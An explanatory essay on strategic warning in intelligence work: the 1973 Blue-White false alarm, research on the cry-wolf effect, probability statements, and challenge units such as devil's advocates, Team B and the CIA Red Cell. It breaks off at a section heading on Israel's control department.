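In the spring of 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt was planning to attack in mid-May to regain the Sinai Peninsula. Some of the most important came from a well-placed Egyptian source of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, and David Elazar, the chief of staff, began preparing the army for war under the code name Blue-White. But Eli Zeira, who had taken over military intelligence the previous October, thought war was unlikely.

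Blue-White consisted mostly of preparations and stopped well short of a general call-up of reserves. By most accounts, the army hurried to form armoured units it had already planned and moved equipment closer to the fronts. Published figures for the cost range from about $10 million to about $35 million. The higher figures may overstate the cost of the alarm, because some of the money went on things the army would have bought anyway. Egypt did not attack in May, and the army ended the alert in August.

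It is still unclear whether the warning was accurate. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, later described the Egyptian moves that spring as a bluff, which would mean the alarm was wrong and Israel responded as he wanted. According to other accounts, he seriously considered an attack and then postponed it, which would mean the Mossad's source was about five months early. The Israeli preparations may also have influenced him, though this is the hardest of the three explanations to establish.

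Writers also disagree about how Blue-White affected Israeli decisions that October, when Egypt and Syria attacked before Israel had called up most of its reserves. In the familiar cry-wolf account, Zeira had been right in the spring when his superiors were wrong, so his reassurances carried more weight in the autumn and nobody was eager to pay for another alert. Others argue that the spring measures left the army better prepared and that its leaders had other reasons to wait.

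There is some evidence for those other reasons. On 19 April 1973, Elazar asked the air force commander, Mordechai Hod, what precautions would deter an attack. According to The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020), Hod replied that the air force would provide as much deterrence as they wanted, and that it could make up for the shortage of tanks in the Sinai and hold off any Egyptian beachhead for 24 hours. Leaders who believed him would have expected to lose little by calling up the reserves late. Under the decision rule, a small avertable loss means a high threshold, so theirs would have been high even without a false alarm in May.

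Elazar, too, still heeded some warnings. Even (2019), in *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, credits him with a clear approach to managing risk and with putting the regular army on high alert and reinforcing the front line the day before the war. Blue-White may well have made a full call-up harder to propose. But this is one case with several plausible causes, so it cannot show how much an unconfirmed alarm usually reduces credibility. Researchers have had to study that effect using warnings of shocks, frost and tornadoes.

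### False alarms in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described his classic experiments on false alarms in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told participants to expect a painful electric shock, let them watch a clock as the time approached, and then cancelled the shock. When he threatened them again, they were less afraid, judging by their heart rate and skin conductivity. Their fear fell more if the cancelled threat had seemed very likely or if the new one resembled it. Explaining afterwards why the shock had not come did not restore the threat's credibility.

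Breznitz gave some participants the threat as three successive warnings, with three minutes to take protective action. Most who acted did so as soon as the first warning began, so an early, tentative warning may matter more than its author expects. However, these experiments measured fear more directly than judgement, and a minister who no longer feels alarmed can still read an estimate and act on it.

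LeClerc's experiment on salting roads came closer to the problem of a warning unit. He and his supervisor later published it as *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015). He used data from 354 students, most of whom had advice from a computer. Each made 60 decisions about whether to salt, at the costs given earlier. LeClerc varied how likely a freeze had to be before the computer advised salting. In all versions, the temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

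| Threshold for advising salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms among them | Freezes missed | Cost of following all the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

The best advice was wrong nearly two-thirds of the time, as expected from the decision rule. Stricter thresholds made the advice wrong less often but led to greater losses overall.

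LeClerc found a cry-wolf effect, but mainly at the most cautious setting. Students whose computer advised salting at a 10% chance of a freeze followed its advice less and made worse decisions than those whose computer used a 20% threshold. Some of their resistance was sensible, because salting was poor value when the chance was between 10% and 20%. Students in the 40% group also followed the advice less, perhaps because it had missed freezes, although they said they trusted it slightly more. People's stated trust in a source is evidently not a reliable guide to whether they will act on it.

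He also compared two ways of getting people to follow good advice. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, which removed 11 false alarms, made no significant difference to decisions, trust or compliance. Keeping the threshold at 20% and telling students the probability of a freeze improved their decisions and compliance. Their average expected cost per night fell from about $1,050 to $991, compared with $920 for someone who always followed the best advice. False alarm rates in the experiment ranged only from 53% to 68%, so it did not test how people treat a source that is wrong six times out of seven.

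A larger experiment by Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, found a small but lasting effect. In it, 2,000 UK residents each went through ten imaginary seasons. They started each season with 500 points, which an extreme season would wipe out. After seeing a forecast, they stated how many points they would pay for protection. One group had false alarms in 48% of the first nine seasons, while the control group had them in 13%. In the tenth season, when every group had accurate forecasts, people who received a warning offered an average of 305 points in the false-alarm group and 330 in the control group.

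The 25-point gap is modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation. But false alarms in the first three seasons reduced payments in the tenth by about as much as recent false alarms did. The researchers concluded that people did not regain lost trust in the warning. Ten rounds played in about ten minutes are a weak basis for predicting behavior over ten years, and the experiment did not test whether a single dramatic success would have restored trust.

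A third group in the same experiment received forecasts that often missed extreme seasons. Its members paid more for protection whether or not they received a warning, and they took less notice of the stated probability when a warning came. A unit that reduced its false alarms but missed more real threats might therefore lose influence in a different way, with anxious leaders overspending on weak warnings.

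### Tornadoes and hurricanes

The field evidence is more divided. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared areas of the United States with different false alarm rates, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. They estimated that false alarms and the length of advance notice had about equally large effects on casualties, so forecasters could not save lives simply by catching more tornadoes if that also meant more false alarms.

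American forecasters later moved in the other direction, and by 2017 they had adopted a higher threshold for warning. As a result, they missed more storms and gave people less warning time, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that he saw merit in reducing false alarms.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. They matched respondents to the official record of tornado warnings in their county over the previous five years. In the average respondent's county, 87% to 88% of warnings had been false, about the same as for the hypothetical unit above. Neither the actual false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. Respondents also had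 little idea what the rate was, and generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

Even more surprisingly, people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to say they took shelter. This may be because people who pay attention to warnings notice the errors but respond anyway, though the surveys cannot show whether that is the reason.

The two results may differ because Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, whereas Lim and colleagues relied on self-reports. In a survey of 804 Americans that Lim and colleagues review, Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict what people thought the rate was, but did predict whether they took protective action. People may become slower to respond without being able to explain why. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that statistical controls do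 not capture, which would weaken the case for a cry-wolf effect.

Hembach-Stunden and colleagues list a 1998 hurricane study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter among those with no clear sign of a cry-wolf effect. Dow and Cutter studied evacuation in North Carolina, where two hurricanes struck in the same year, and did not find the lower response to the second that a cry-wolf effect would produce. However, they had no measure of the warnings' credibility before the first storm, so they could have missed some loss of trust.

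People may react worst to false alarms caused by faulty equipment. In Carnation, Washington, a warning siren repeatedly went off by mistake. Each time, the mayor drove up to the evacuation site and found that "nobody's coming up", as he told Nautilus for *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. People can't tell from a siren why it went off, so those who no longer trust it have no other information by which to judge the alarm.

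Taken together, the studies suggest that false alarms probably do weaken people's response to later warnings, but usually only modestly. In the controlled experiments, people who had been through many false alarms still responded to warnings, though somewhat less. The tornado casualties are the most serious evidence that a modest change in behaviour can have large consequences.

### From the public to a few senior officials

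No experiment has tested how national leaders respond to decades of unconfirmed alarms, but some differences between leaders and the public suggest that leaders may be harder to keep persuaded. Most residents in the tornado surveys did not know how often warnings had been false, whereas a minister and his critics will remember a mobilisation he paid for. Calling up reservists also disrupts the economy and may frighten the other side into mobilising, while sheltering from a tornado takes only part of an evening. Leaders also have political reasons for not acting that are unrelated to the record of past warnings.

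An adversary planning a surprise attack can also exploit this effect by deliberately causing several false alarms first. Sadat claimed to have done something like this. The arithmetic of false alarms is therefore less reassuring here than in weather forecasting, because the opponent can choose to attack just when the defenders have lost patience.

Unlike a household hearing a siren, officials can ask to see the evidence and question the analyst. In laboratory experiments with machine alarms, most participants ignored many alarms once half or fewer were genuine, but this happened much less when they could check whether an alarm was valid. How busy they were also made a difference, which is a concern when the person being warned is a president. Turnover may also reduce the effect of past false alarms, since new leaders did not experience them, although their advisers may pass on the unit's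 reputation without the details.

Averages from large groups are also a poor guide to how a handful of people will respond. If false alarms lead one household in ten to ignore a tornado warning, the other nine still take shelter, but a single defence minister who ignores a warning of war for the same reason can leave the whole country exposed.

### Whether stating probabilities helps

In experiments on frost and extreme seasons, people used a stated probability despite false alarms. Students who saw the probability of a freeze made better decisions at every false alarm rate that LeClerc tested. In the British experiment, the stated probability generally affected payments more than a history of false alarms did, and people with that history were just as sensitive to the probability as the controls.

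Stating a probability also makes an unconfirmed alarm easier to defend. The hypothetical unit would be wrong six times out of seven if it announced that an attack was coming. A quiet year would not contradict a forecast of a 14% chance, which a leader could also weigh against the downsides of acting. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, compares unconfirmed warnings to fire insurance, which nobody regards as a mistake just because the house did not burn down. He also thinks that exaggerating how likely or imminent a disaster is damages a warning's credibility more than exaggerating how bad it would be.

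It is better to state the uncertainty in the original warning than after the alarm has failed. Transparent agencies can reduce scepticism and increase trust in both the message and its source, according to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023). But an explanation given only after Breznitz had cancelled the shock did not regain his participants' trust.

The numbers are harder to estimate in strategic warning. Forecasters can check their estimates of frost against thousands of nights, whereas an analyst who puts the chance of invasion at 14% may have only a few comparable crises to draw on. A precise figure could make a guess look like a measurement, so a range such as 10% to 20% would often be more honest. That range would also be enough to decide the hypothetical case, because all of it lies above the 5% threshold.

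Leaders may also hear "14%" as "probably not" and move on. LeClerc notes that people sometimes treat probabilities near zero as no risk. The unit can guard against this by giving the usual level of risk alongside the current one. In the hypothetical case, it would tell the President that the chance of an attack this year is about one in seven, which is seven times the normal level. It would add that a precaution costing a twentieth of the loss it would avert is worth taking once the chance of attack reaches one in twenty.

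## How devil's advocates and red cells challenge the prevailing view

A stated probability is no better than the assumptions behind it. In October 1973 most American analysts assumed that Egypt and Syria would not start a war they were likely to lose. Asked for a percentage, they would presumably have given a low one, and it would have misled the White House as badly as their actual words did. A challenge unit is meant to attack such assumptions before the judgement goes out.

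### Colby's search for an automatic challenge

The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, where from the late sixteenth century an official had to collect every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood. Kissinger wanted something similar from the CIA well before the October war. In 1970 he suggested to Richard Helms, then Director of Central Intelligence, that analysts might occasionally play devil's advocate. In June 1973 he told William Colby, the incoming Director, that he did not want "any consensus language".

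William Colby had been Director of Central Intelligence for a month when the October 1973 war began. Analysts who had watched a confrontation for years had stopped finding it alarming, and their agreement with one another made them more confident than the evidence justified. That autumn Colby wrote to Kissinger that the agencies needed "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus". In December his staff made its first recommendations, which were a forum across all the agencies to fight fixed ideas and a challenge mechanism outside the intelligence community. The staff noted that everyone wanted a challenge mechanism but would disagree over the details.

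Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, who ran Colby's staff for the intelligence community, began experimenting at once. In January 1974 one of his officers played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts, and Graham then asked Colby how to make such roles permanent. By November his staff had tried the technique three times, once on a paper about Soviet détente policy. Graham thought it might be especially useful for National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' joint formal assessments, when the same conclusions had passed unanimously year after year. The advocate would write an "artificial" dissent, labeled as such, for an annex.

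### The 1974 study

The staff's Product Review Division spent most of the year on a fuller study, *A Proposal for a "Challenge Mechanism" for the Intelligence Community* (November 1974). It relied mainly on interviews with National Intelligence Officers and past and present managers of analysis, because no scheme could succeed without them. That was sensible, but it meant asking people whether they wanted their own work challenged.

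The division had found a gap in how estimates were reviewed. Until 1973 a Board of National Estimates had questioned every major estimate, with one or more of its members in effect acting as devil's advocates. The National Intelligence Officers who replaced the board had no drafting staff, so they depended on analysts who spent most of their time on current intelligence. Fewer people could now object to a paper before it reached its readers.

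Most of the managers still disliked the idea of a formal challenger. Many thought that analysts and their supervisors should have these arguments among themselves, as early as possible. They said some papers had to reach the National Security Council too quickly for an extra round of debate. Some said a devil's advocate drifts towards extreme positions, partly because he and everyone else know that he is acting. One National Intelligence Officer asked whether the agencies would pass on an advocate's paper that they had no reason to think was right and "simply ask the policymakers to worry about it". George Carver, who headed the National Intelligence Officers, expected such papers to confuse their readers.

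The division set out a wide range of possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who would do the challenging |
|---|---|
| Ad hoc | A challenger or consultants chosen for a particular paper |
| Panel | Three or four "very impressive and knowledgeable figures" |
| Existing body | The National Intelligence Officers, the Product Review Division or the CIA's Office of Political Research |
| New office | A staff as large as the whole National Intelligence Officer structure |

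It added that managers generally found the options "least likely to have a real impact" on analysis the most acceptable. A director who let managers choose would therefore tend to get a challenge unit that had little effect on analysis.

Richard Shryock, the head of the division, had led the post-mortem on the October war, and he wanted to narrow the task. He thought a challenger should mainly help analysts with three occupational hazards: preconceptions, mutual reassurance and the habit of following every new report. He considered sending dissents to policymakers secondary. The best challenger, in his view, would not share the specialists' preconceptions or read all the current intelligence. Such a person would know less than the specialists but might notice something they had stopped seeing.

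### Carver's objection and the 1975 compromise

Carver attacked the proposal in a February 1975 memo called "Devilish Advocacy". He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that assuming they always are was rash and showed a worrying lack of confidence in the analysts.

If agreed judgements are right nine times out of ten, a devil's advocate who must always dissent will be wrong nine times out of ten. Readers learn nothing from the mere fact that he dissents, because he would have done so anyway. The chance that the agreed judgement is wrong stays at 10%.

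Suppose the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, and a sincere dissenter objects in 60% of those cases and in 10% of the cases where the majority is right. When the dissenter objects, the chance that the majority is wrong rises from 10% to 40%. A devil's advocate is assigned to object either way, so the objection itself is not evidence that the majority is wrong. It can change a reader's mind only through the quality of its arguments, which a busy official has to find time to examine.

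Carver did accept that the agencies had to take special care over papers on which almost everyone agreed, and over judgements where an error could be disastrous. Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, based a compromise on this common ground and sent it to Colby the same month. National Intelligence Officers would ensure that papers represented minority views properly, and would report on the main disputes and how seriously they had considered them. For selected papers, the head of the National Intelligence Officers would appoint a senior officer as devil's advocate. That officer would argue the opposing case, look for other dissenters, and stay with the paper from start to finish.

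A paper would normally qualify if it was unusually important to US interests, if its judgements were clearly controversial, or if a mistake in it could do serious harm. The harm test fits the decision rule for warnings because it directs effort to the cases where the loss would be greatest. The controversy test is much less useful because a controversial paper already has critics. The assessment of October 1973 was dangerous because so few people disputed it. Wilson's plan also let Carver choose the challenger, although he had just argued against having one.

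No known evidence shows that Colby made a decision or that the United States Intelligence Board took the matter up again. His initiative had produced some experiments and a good study of the difficulties, but no permanent person or group to challenge the prevailing view.

### Team B and other experiments

The best-known American challenge exercise began in August 1975, when a board of outsiders that advised President Ford asked for a competing analysis of Soviet strategic forces. CIA director William Colby put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Teams of outside experts, known as B Teams, received the same intelligence as the CIA's analysts and studied Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives.

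The teams on air defence and missile accuracy worked quietly and constructively. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, wrote a long attack on the government's analysts, which somebody promptly leaked. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on such exercises, said at its launch that hardliners in the Ford administration had disliked the CIA's conclusions and wanted a reassessment (Council on Foreign Relations transcript, *Red Team*). The members of Pipes's team believed what they wrote, so their dissent was not artificial. But when officials choose challengers whose answer they already know, the exercise can easily replace one orthodoxy with another.

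Smaller efforts continued inside the agencies. When officials considered abolishing the Strategic Warning Staff in 1978, its defenders described it as a devil's advocate and as the Director's "insurance" against another Pearl Harbor. From 1977 a Senior Review Panel, originally made up of a diplomat, a retired general and an academic, also had the job of criticising important papers. In 1982, nine years after the October war, the panel examined whether to use devil's advocacy more regularly. It judged the record mixed but the technique promising, and recommended trying it on one or two subjects.

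One example of the technique is a paper on the Iran-Iraq war that the CIA's head of Near Eastern analysis sent the Director in 1986. Most observers believed that an Iranian victory would encourage Tehran to export its revolution. The paper made a case that victory would instead moderate both governments and bring the smaller Gulf states closer to the United States. By then the CIA's journal had reprinted an Israeli officer's account of the permanent devil's advocate office in his country's military intelligence.

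### Assigned and sincere dissent in experiments

Psychologists later tested the complaint that role-played dissent is artificial. The best-known experiment is *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers. Some groups included a person who sincerely disagreed with the majority, while others included a devil's advocate assigned to argue the minority position. The devil's advocate groups either did not know what the advocate really thought, knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, or knew that the advocate disagreed with it.

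The sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate, even when the group knew that the advocate believed the assigned view. Being assigned the role seems to weaken the effect, whatever the person thinks. A related study that Nemeth and others published the same year suggested another danger, that people who hear a devil's advocate may think up new arguments for what they already believe.

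Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) reached a similar result with 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Real disagreement among the members did more than a devil's advocate to keep groups from searching mainly for information that supported the option they preferred.

The evidence for devil's advocates is stronger when they are compared with no challenge. Charles Schwenk's meta-analysis of laboratory studies (1990) found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received only the recommendation. David Schweiger and colleagues (1986) also found that groups using a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups seeking consensus. However, the consensus groups were happier with the process and more willing to accept the outcome, and the managers of 1974 had a similar preference for consensus.

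These exercises were short, and nobody in them risked a promotion by disagreeing. In an intelligence agency, the sincere dissenter may be too junior to be heard, as the National Security Agency's intern was in 1973, or may prefer to keep quiet. An assigned advocate at least has permission to object. On this evidence, the most promising part of Wilson's plan was the duty to look for people who already disagreed, because their objections would be sincere and the advocate's rank would help them get a hearing.

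### The 9/11 Commission on imagination

After al-Qaeda hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon on 11 September 2001, the 9/11 Commission found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of its 2004 report, called for "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". The commissioners thought that finding an expert who could imagine an aircraft as a weapon was not enough.

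Several people had imagined a suicide attack by aircraft before September 11, 2001. In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the President's orders on what the pilots could do, and there was no procedure for getting those orders. The exercise ended without a clear solution. In August 1999, aviation security analysts listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among al-Qaeda's options but thought it a last resort, because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered adding a scenario to an exercise about a war in Korea in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon, but they dropped it as unrealistic and distracting.

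What was missing, in the commissioners' view, was a routine for turning a scenario into action. They believed that the agencies had already developed one to prevent another Pearl Harbor. Most versions of it had four steps:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify indicators for the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those indicators where feasible.
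4. Adopt defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least arrange to get earlier warning.

This is essentially the watch centre's method with defence added as a final step. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the agencies had regularly applied it to al-Qaeda, except in their work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had taken over responsibility for warning of terrorism, and its 30 to 40 analysts worked mostly on questions about collecting intelligence. The CIA wrote no assessment of possible hijacking scenarios. A list of indicators for a suicide hijacking might have included extremists taking flying lessons, but nobody had reason to compile one unless they already took the scenario seriously.

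The centre set up a branch for strategic assessments in July 2001, and the branch's chief started work on 10 September. A later review by the CIA's inspector general, quoted on the blog Isegoria, found that the centre's main analytic group had produced only one piece of alternative analysis before the 11 September attacks. The group's analysts recalled that they "did not have the luxury" of doing such analysis.

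Clarke told the commissioners that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands of reports of terrorist threats, which is a reason to doubt that another imaginative paper would have helped. Wohlstetter had described this problem of noise, and imagination alone makes it worse by adding possibilities. The commissioners' four steps partly address the problem, because collectors can look for evidence of the most dangerous scenarios and defenders can fix some weaknesses without knowing when an attack will come.

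Even when a red team physically demonstrated a weakness, its findings did not always lead to action. From 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration had its own red team of six or seven security experts, who consistently got weapons and explosives past airport screeners. According to Zenko, the team reported its findings, but the agency did little to make the airline industry improve.

### What kind of warning failed

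A rival view, with much to support it, is that strategic warning before 9/11 was good enough and that tactical warning failed. In July 1995 a National Intelligence Estimate predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and named the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable points. In August 2001 a briefing article for the country's most senior officials was titled "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in the US". Presidents Clinton and Bush both told the commissioners that they had understood Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, to be a danger. They did not know the date, the method or the targets.

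The usual definitions support this view. John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, who wrote a book on strategic warning, require only that strategic warning alert senior leaders to an important threat or opportunity that calls for a policy decision, according to a review in The Cipher Brief. By that standard, leaders had strategic warning several times. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, both administrations did receive it, but the government did not fully appreciate that al-Qaeda had changed from a strategic warning problem into a tactical one.

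The commissioners thought the strategic picture was incomplete. The 1997 update of the national estimate on terrorism gave bin Laden only three sentences and did not mention al-Qaeda, although new intelligence had shown that he headed his own terrorist group. The agencies completed no further national estimate on terrorism before the attacks. Officials never settled whether al-Qaeda was a new kind of enemy or a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months. On 4 September 2001, Clarke was still asking Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, whether al-Qaeda was "a big deal".

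The two sides agree on most of the facts, and the decision rule helps show where they differ. Leaders had been told that an attack was fairly likely, but they had a poor idea of the loss it could cause. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 11, 2001. Even Clarke, in the same note, asked Rice to imagine hundreds of deaths, and the attack killed nearly 3,000 people. If leaders multiply a high probability by too small a loss, they will reject expensive measures they should take. On that reading, strategic warning did reach them but left out the scale of the possible loss, which they needed to make the decision, so "adequate" seems too generous.

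The Hoover Institution's *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again*, published twenty years after the September 11 attacks, accepts that the agencies saw the danger coming. It attributes their failure to organisations that were still built to fight a different enemy. A unit that only proposes scenarios may help with a lack of imagination, but it could do little to change how the agencies are organised.

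### How the CIA Red Cell works

Around midnight on 12 September 2001, before any inquiry had found that the CIA needed more imagination, George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, asked for a group of contrarian thinkers. Jami Miscik, a senior manager of analysis, set it up the next morning with two senior analysts. Tenet chose the name Red Cell because it sounded conspiratorial. He wanted its members to tell him things others did not and to make senior officials uncomfortable. "Tenet charged us to piss off senior analysts," said Paul Frandano, a co-director in the first four years, according to the account on Isegoria.

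The original team had six or seven people, including junior and senior CIA analysts, an analyst from the National Security Agency and a CIA case officer, whose usual work was running agents. Tenet had deliberately excluded terrorism experts, and only one member specialised in the Middle East. Zenko calls the reason the "tyranny of expertise", meaning that people who know a subject in detail are the least likely to see another way of framing it. Shryock had made almost the same argument in 1974.

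Analysts from other parts of the intelligence community have since joined the unit on temporary tours, according to Peter Clement, a former senior manager of CIA analysis. Rotation helps to stop a challenge unit from developing fixed ideas of its own. It may also make analysts less frank if they will soon return to their old office and work with the colleagues they have annoyed. Zenko found that the best members of red teams were often very young or near the end of their careers. People in the armed forces use the term "terminal colonel" for a colonel who no longer expects to become a general and so speaks freely.

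For about a year the Red Cell wrote only about terrorism. Tenet then extended its work to everything the CIA covered, according to Mark Henshaw, who spent three years in the unit and spoke to the news magazine WORLD for *Red Cell insider*. The unit has also tried to time its papers to the President's schedule and to diplomatic events. Even a clever paper will probably go unread if nobody in the White House is worried about its subject.

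Red Cell papers skip the coordination required for an ordinary assessment that represents several agencies. In coordination, each agency has to accept the text, much as the Watch Committee's members once had to. Zenko says that this process "sands down all the rough edges". One person approves each Red Cell paper and almost never rejects one. The early memos ran to about three pages and carried a distinctive stamp, along with a notice that they aimed to provoke thought rather than give an authoritative assessment.

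Only a few of the unit's papers are public. One early memo was titled "How Usama Might Try to Sink the US Economy". Another, "The View from Usama's Cave", tried to reconstruct bin Laden's thinking. Two declassified papers from March 2003 considered what would happen if Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi president, went into exile. The first, dated 13 March, is number 107. If the unit numbered its reports from the beginning, it was writing about six a month. The second is dated 18 March, the day after President Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave Iraq.

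A memo of 11 March 2010, subtitled "Why Counting on Apathy Might Not Be Enough", dealt with West European support for the war in Afghanistan. The Council on Foreign Relations gives it to students as a model. The memo questioned an assumption that officials had found convenient, which is also the method used in warning of a surprise attack, though the subject is quite different.

### How much influence the Red Cell has had

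There is good evidence that senior officials read the papers. Robert Gates, a former Director of Central Intelligence who later became defence secretary, and Stephen Hadley, a former national security adviser, told Zenko that they read every one they received and that each had made them think differently, "even if for a moment". Richard Haass, who received the papers at the State Department, said at the book launch that he had read them too. He found them a break from the usual intelligence and compared reading them to exercising different muscles.

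There is much less evidence that the papers changed decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations' teaching notes for Zenko's book list the Red Cell's analyses before the 2011 raid that killed bin Laden as an example of successful red teaming. Several groups had independently estimated the probability that bin Laden was living in the compound in Pakistan. The main assessment was right, and the challenge was valuable mostly because it tested a belief on which the President was about to risk soldiers' lives. It is hard to say whether the President would have decided differently without the challenge.

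The Red Cell existed when the intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The error shows that having a well-regarded challenge unit is not enough to protect an important judgement from a shared mistake. It does not prove that the unit was useless, since the Red Cell could cover only some subjects and had no power to change anyone else's assessment.

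Philip Mudd, who helped run analysis at the Counterterrorist Center, did not object to what the Red Cell wrote, but he would ask, "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?" The National Intelligence Officer had raised the same question in 1974, and the Red Cell's format does not really answer it. A three-page scenario gives readers something to think about, but no probability, list of indicators or measure to consider. The 9/11 Commission's second and third steps would supply some of what is missing, if someone then passed the most worrying scenarios to a watch centre.

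Carmen Medina, another senior analyst, complained that the early team was "way too masculine and way too white" and therefore missed perspectives from the developing world. Her criticism has force on analytic grounds alone. Leaving out specialists removes one set of shared assumptions, but people with similar backgrounds may share others without noticing.

Zenko says that red teaming changes how people see a problem, but often only temporarily, because they return to their old habits of mind. Readers also get used to the unit. Haass suggested that a team with "red" in its name is easy to dismiss as a bunch of gadflies, and wondered whether an unlabelled one would be more dangerous to the bureaucracy, in a good sense. It might be, but readers could then mistake its speculation for the agencies' considered judgement, as Carver feared.

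The Red Cell label helps a unit survive many quiet years, because its papers make no forecasts and nobody can count them as false alarms when their scenarios do not happen. But the unit also cannot build up a record of being right. Predicting one major attack gives a watch centre a strong argument for its budget, whereas a red cell that described the attack beforehand may also have described fifty others that never happened. The red cell's standing depends on whether readers find its papers useful and on whoever is in charge.

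Henshaw stressed the second of these. Experts resented the unit because it could send policymakers a scenario that the experts had ruled out years before, without clearing it with them. He said that bureaucratic pressure to "neuter it or squash it" was inevitable, that this had happened in the CIA, and that without a supportive leader such a unit ends up marginalised or disbanded. As a former member he had reason to take its side, but Zenko, who interviewed more than 200 people in many kinds of organisation, also put the boss's support first among his conditions for success. Zenko described advising a US government agency that wanted to red-team its work on Syria. When he explained the conditions, the officials realised that their superiors would not accept a challenge to the existing plan.

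The latest firm confirmation that the Red Cell was operating dates from September 2021, when Clement wrote that it "continues to this day". Robert Ovelmen became its co-chief just after 9/11 and stayed until he retired. He returned to its lessons in September 2026 in The Cipher Brief's *Navigating a More Uncertain World*, written with Maria Langan-Riekhof, a former vice chair of the National Intelligence Council, and Lincoln Krause. The unit has clearly kept its reputation among people who worked in or near it, but its current condition is less certain.

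### Challenge as a duty for every analyst

After 9/11 and the mistake over Iraq, Congress and the agencies also tried to make challenge a routine part of all analysis. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required the new Director of National Intelligence to assign a person or office to ensure that agencies across the intelligence community carried out, where appropriate, alternative analysis, "commonly referred to as 'red team analysis'", of the information and conclusions in their papers. Congress left the Director to decide how to meet this requirement.

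In March 2005, the presidential commission on the Iraq intelligence failure recommended a formal system of competing and openly contrarian analysis by groups that were "licensed to be troublesome". It also wanted these groups to challenge the consensus from more than one direction. Pipes's team had challenged the CIA only by taking a harder line on the Soviet Union, and a group that always argues for the greater danger soon becomes as predictable as the consensus.

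The Director's office turned the general duty into a rule in June 2007 with Intelligence Community Directive 203, which set standards for all analytic papers. One standard was that a paper "incorporates alternative analysis where appropriate". The 2015 revision renamed this "analysis of alternatives" and described it as a systematic evaluation of different hypotheses. Under the directive, this was particularly important when uncertainty was great or an unlikely event could have a large impact. The agencies trained analysts in structured techniques for this, such as listing competing explanations and checking each piece of evidence against all of them.

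This applies the idea of distributed warning to challenge, and the managers interviewed in 1974 would have recognised it as what they had asked for. It has advantages over a separate unit. The argument takes place while analysts are still forming their view, it reaches far more papers than six or seven people could, and a new director cannot abolish it by closing one office. Separate teams have struggled in parts of the government, including the armed forces, where *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) describes a decline in red teaming.

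The disadvantage is that analysts must now challenge their own judgments. Zenko's main argument for outside teams is that "you can't grade your own homework", and analysts with a deadline can satisfy the standard by adding a paragraph on an alternative they do not take seriously. The words "where appropriate" also leave them considerable discretion. Under this standard, the analysts who had already ruled out an Arab attack in October 1973 would also have decided whether the possibility deserved a serious alternative assessment.

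## Israel's control department from 1974 to the attack of 7 October 2023

Israel's military intelligence directorate, known by the Hebrew acronym Aman, has had a control department since 1974 to challenge its analysts' conclusions. Israelis usually call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that roughly means "the opposite is more likely". By his own account, the department's head warned in September 2023 that Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled the Gaza Strip, would soon start a confrontation. Hamas's attack on 7 October took Israel by surprise and killed about 1,200 people.

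### The belief that failed in 1973

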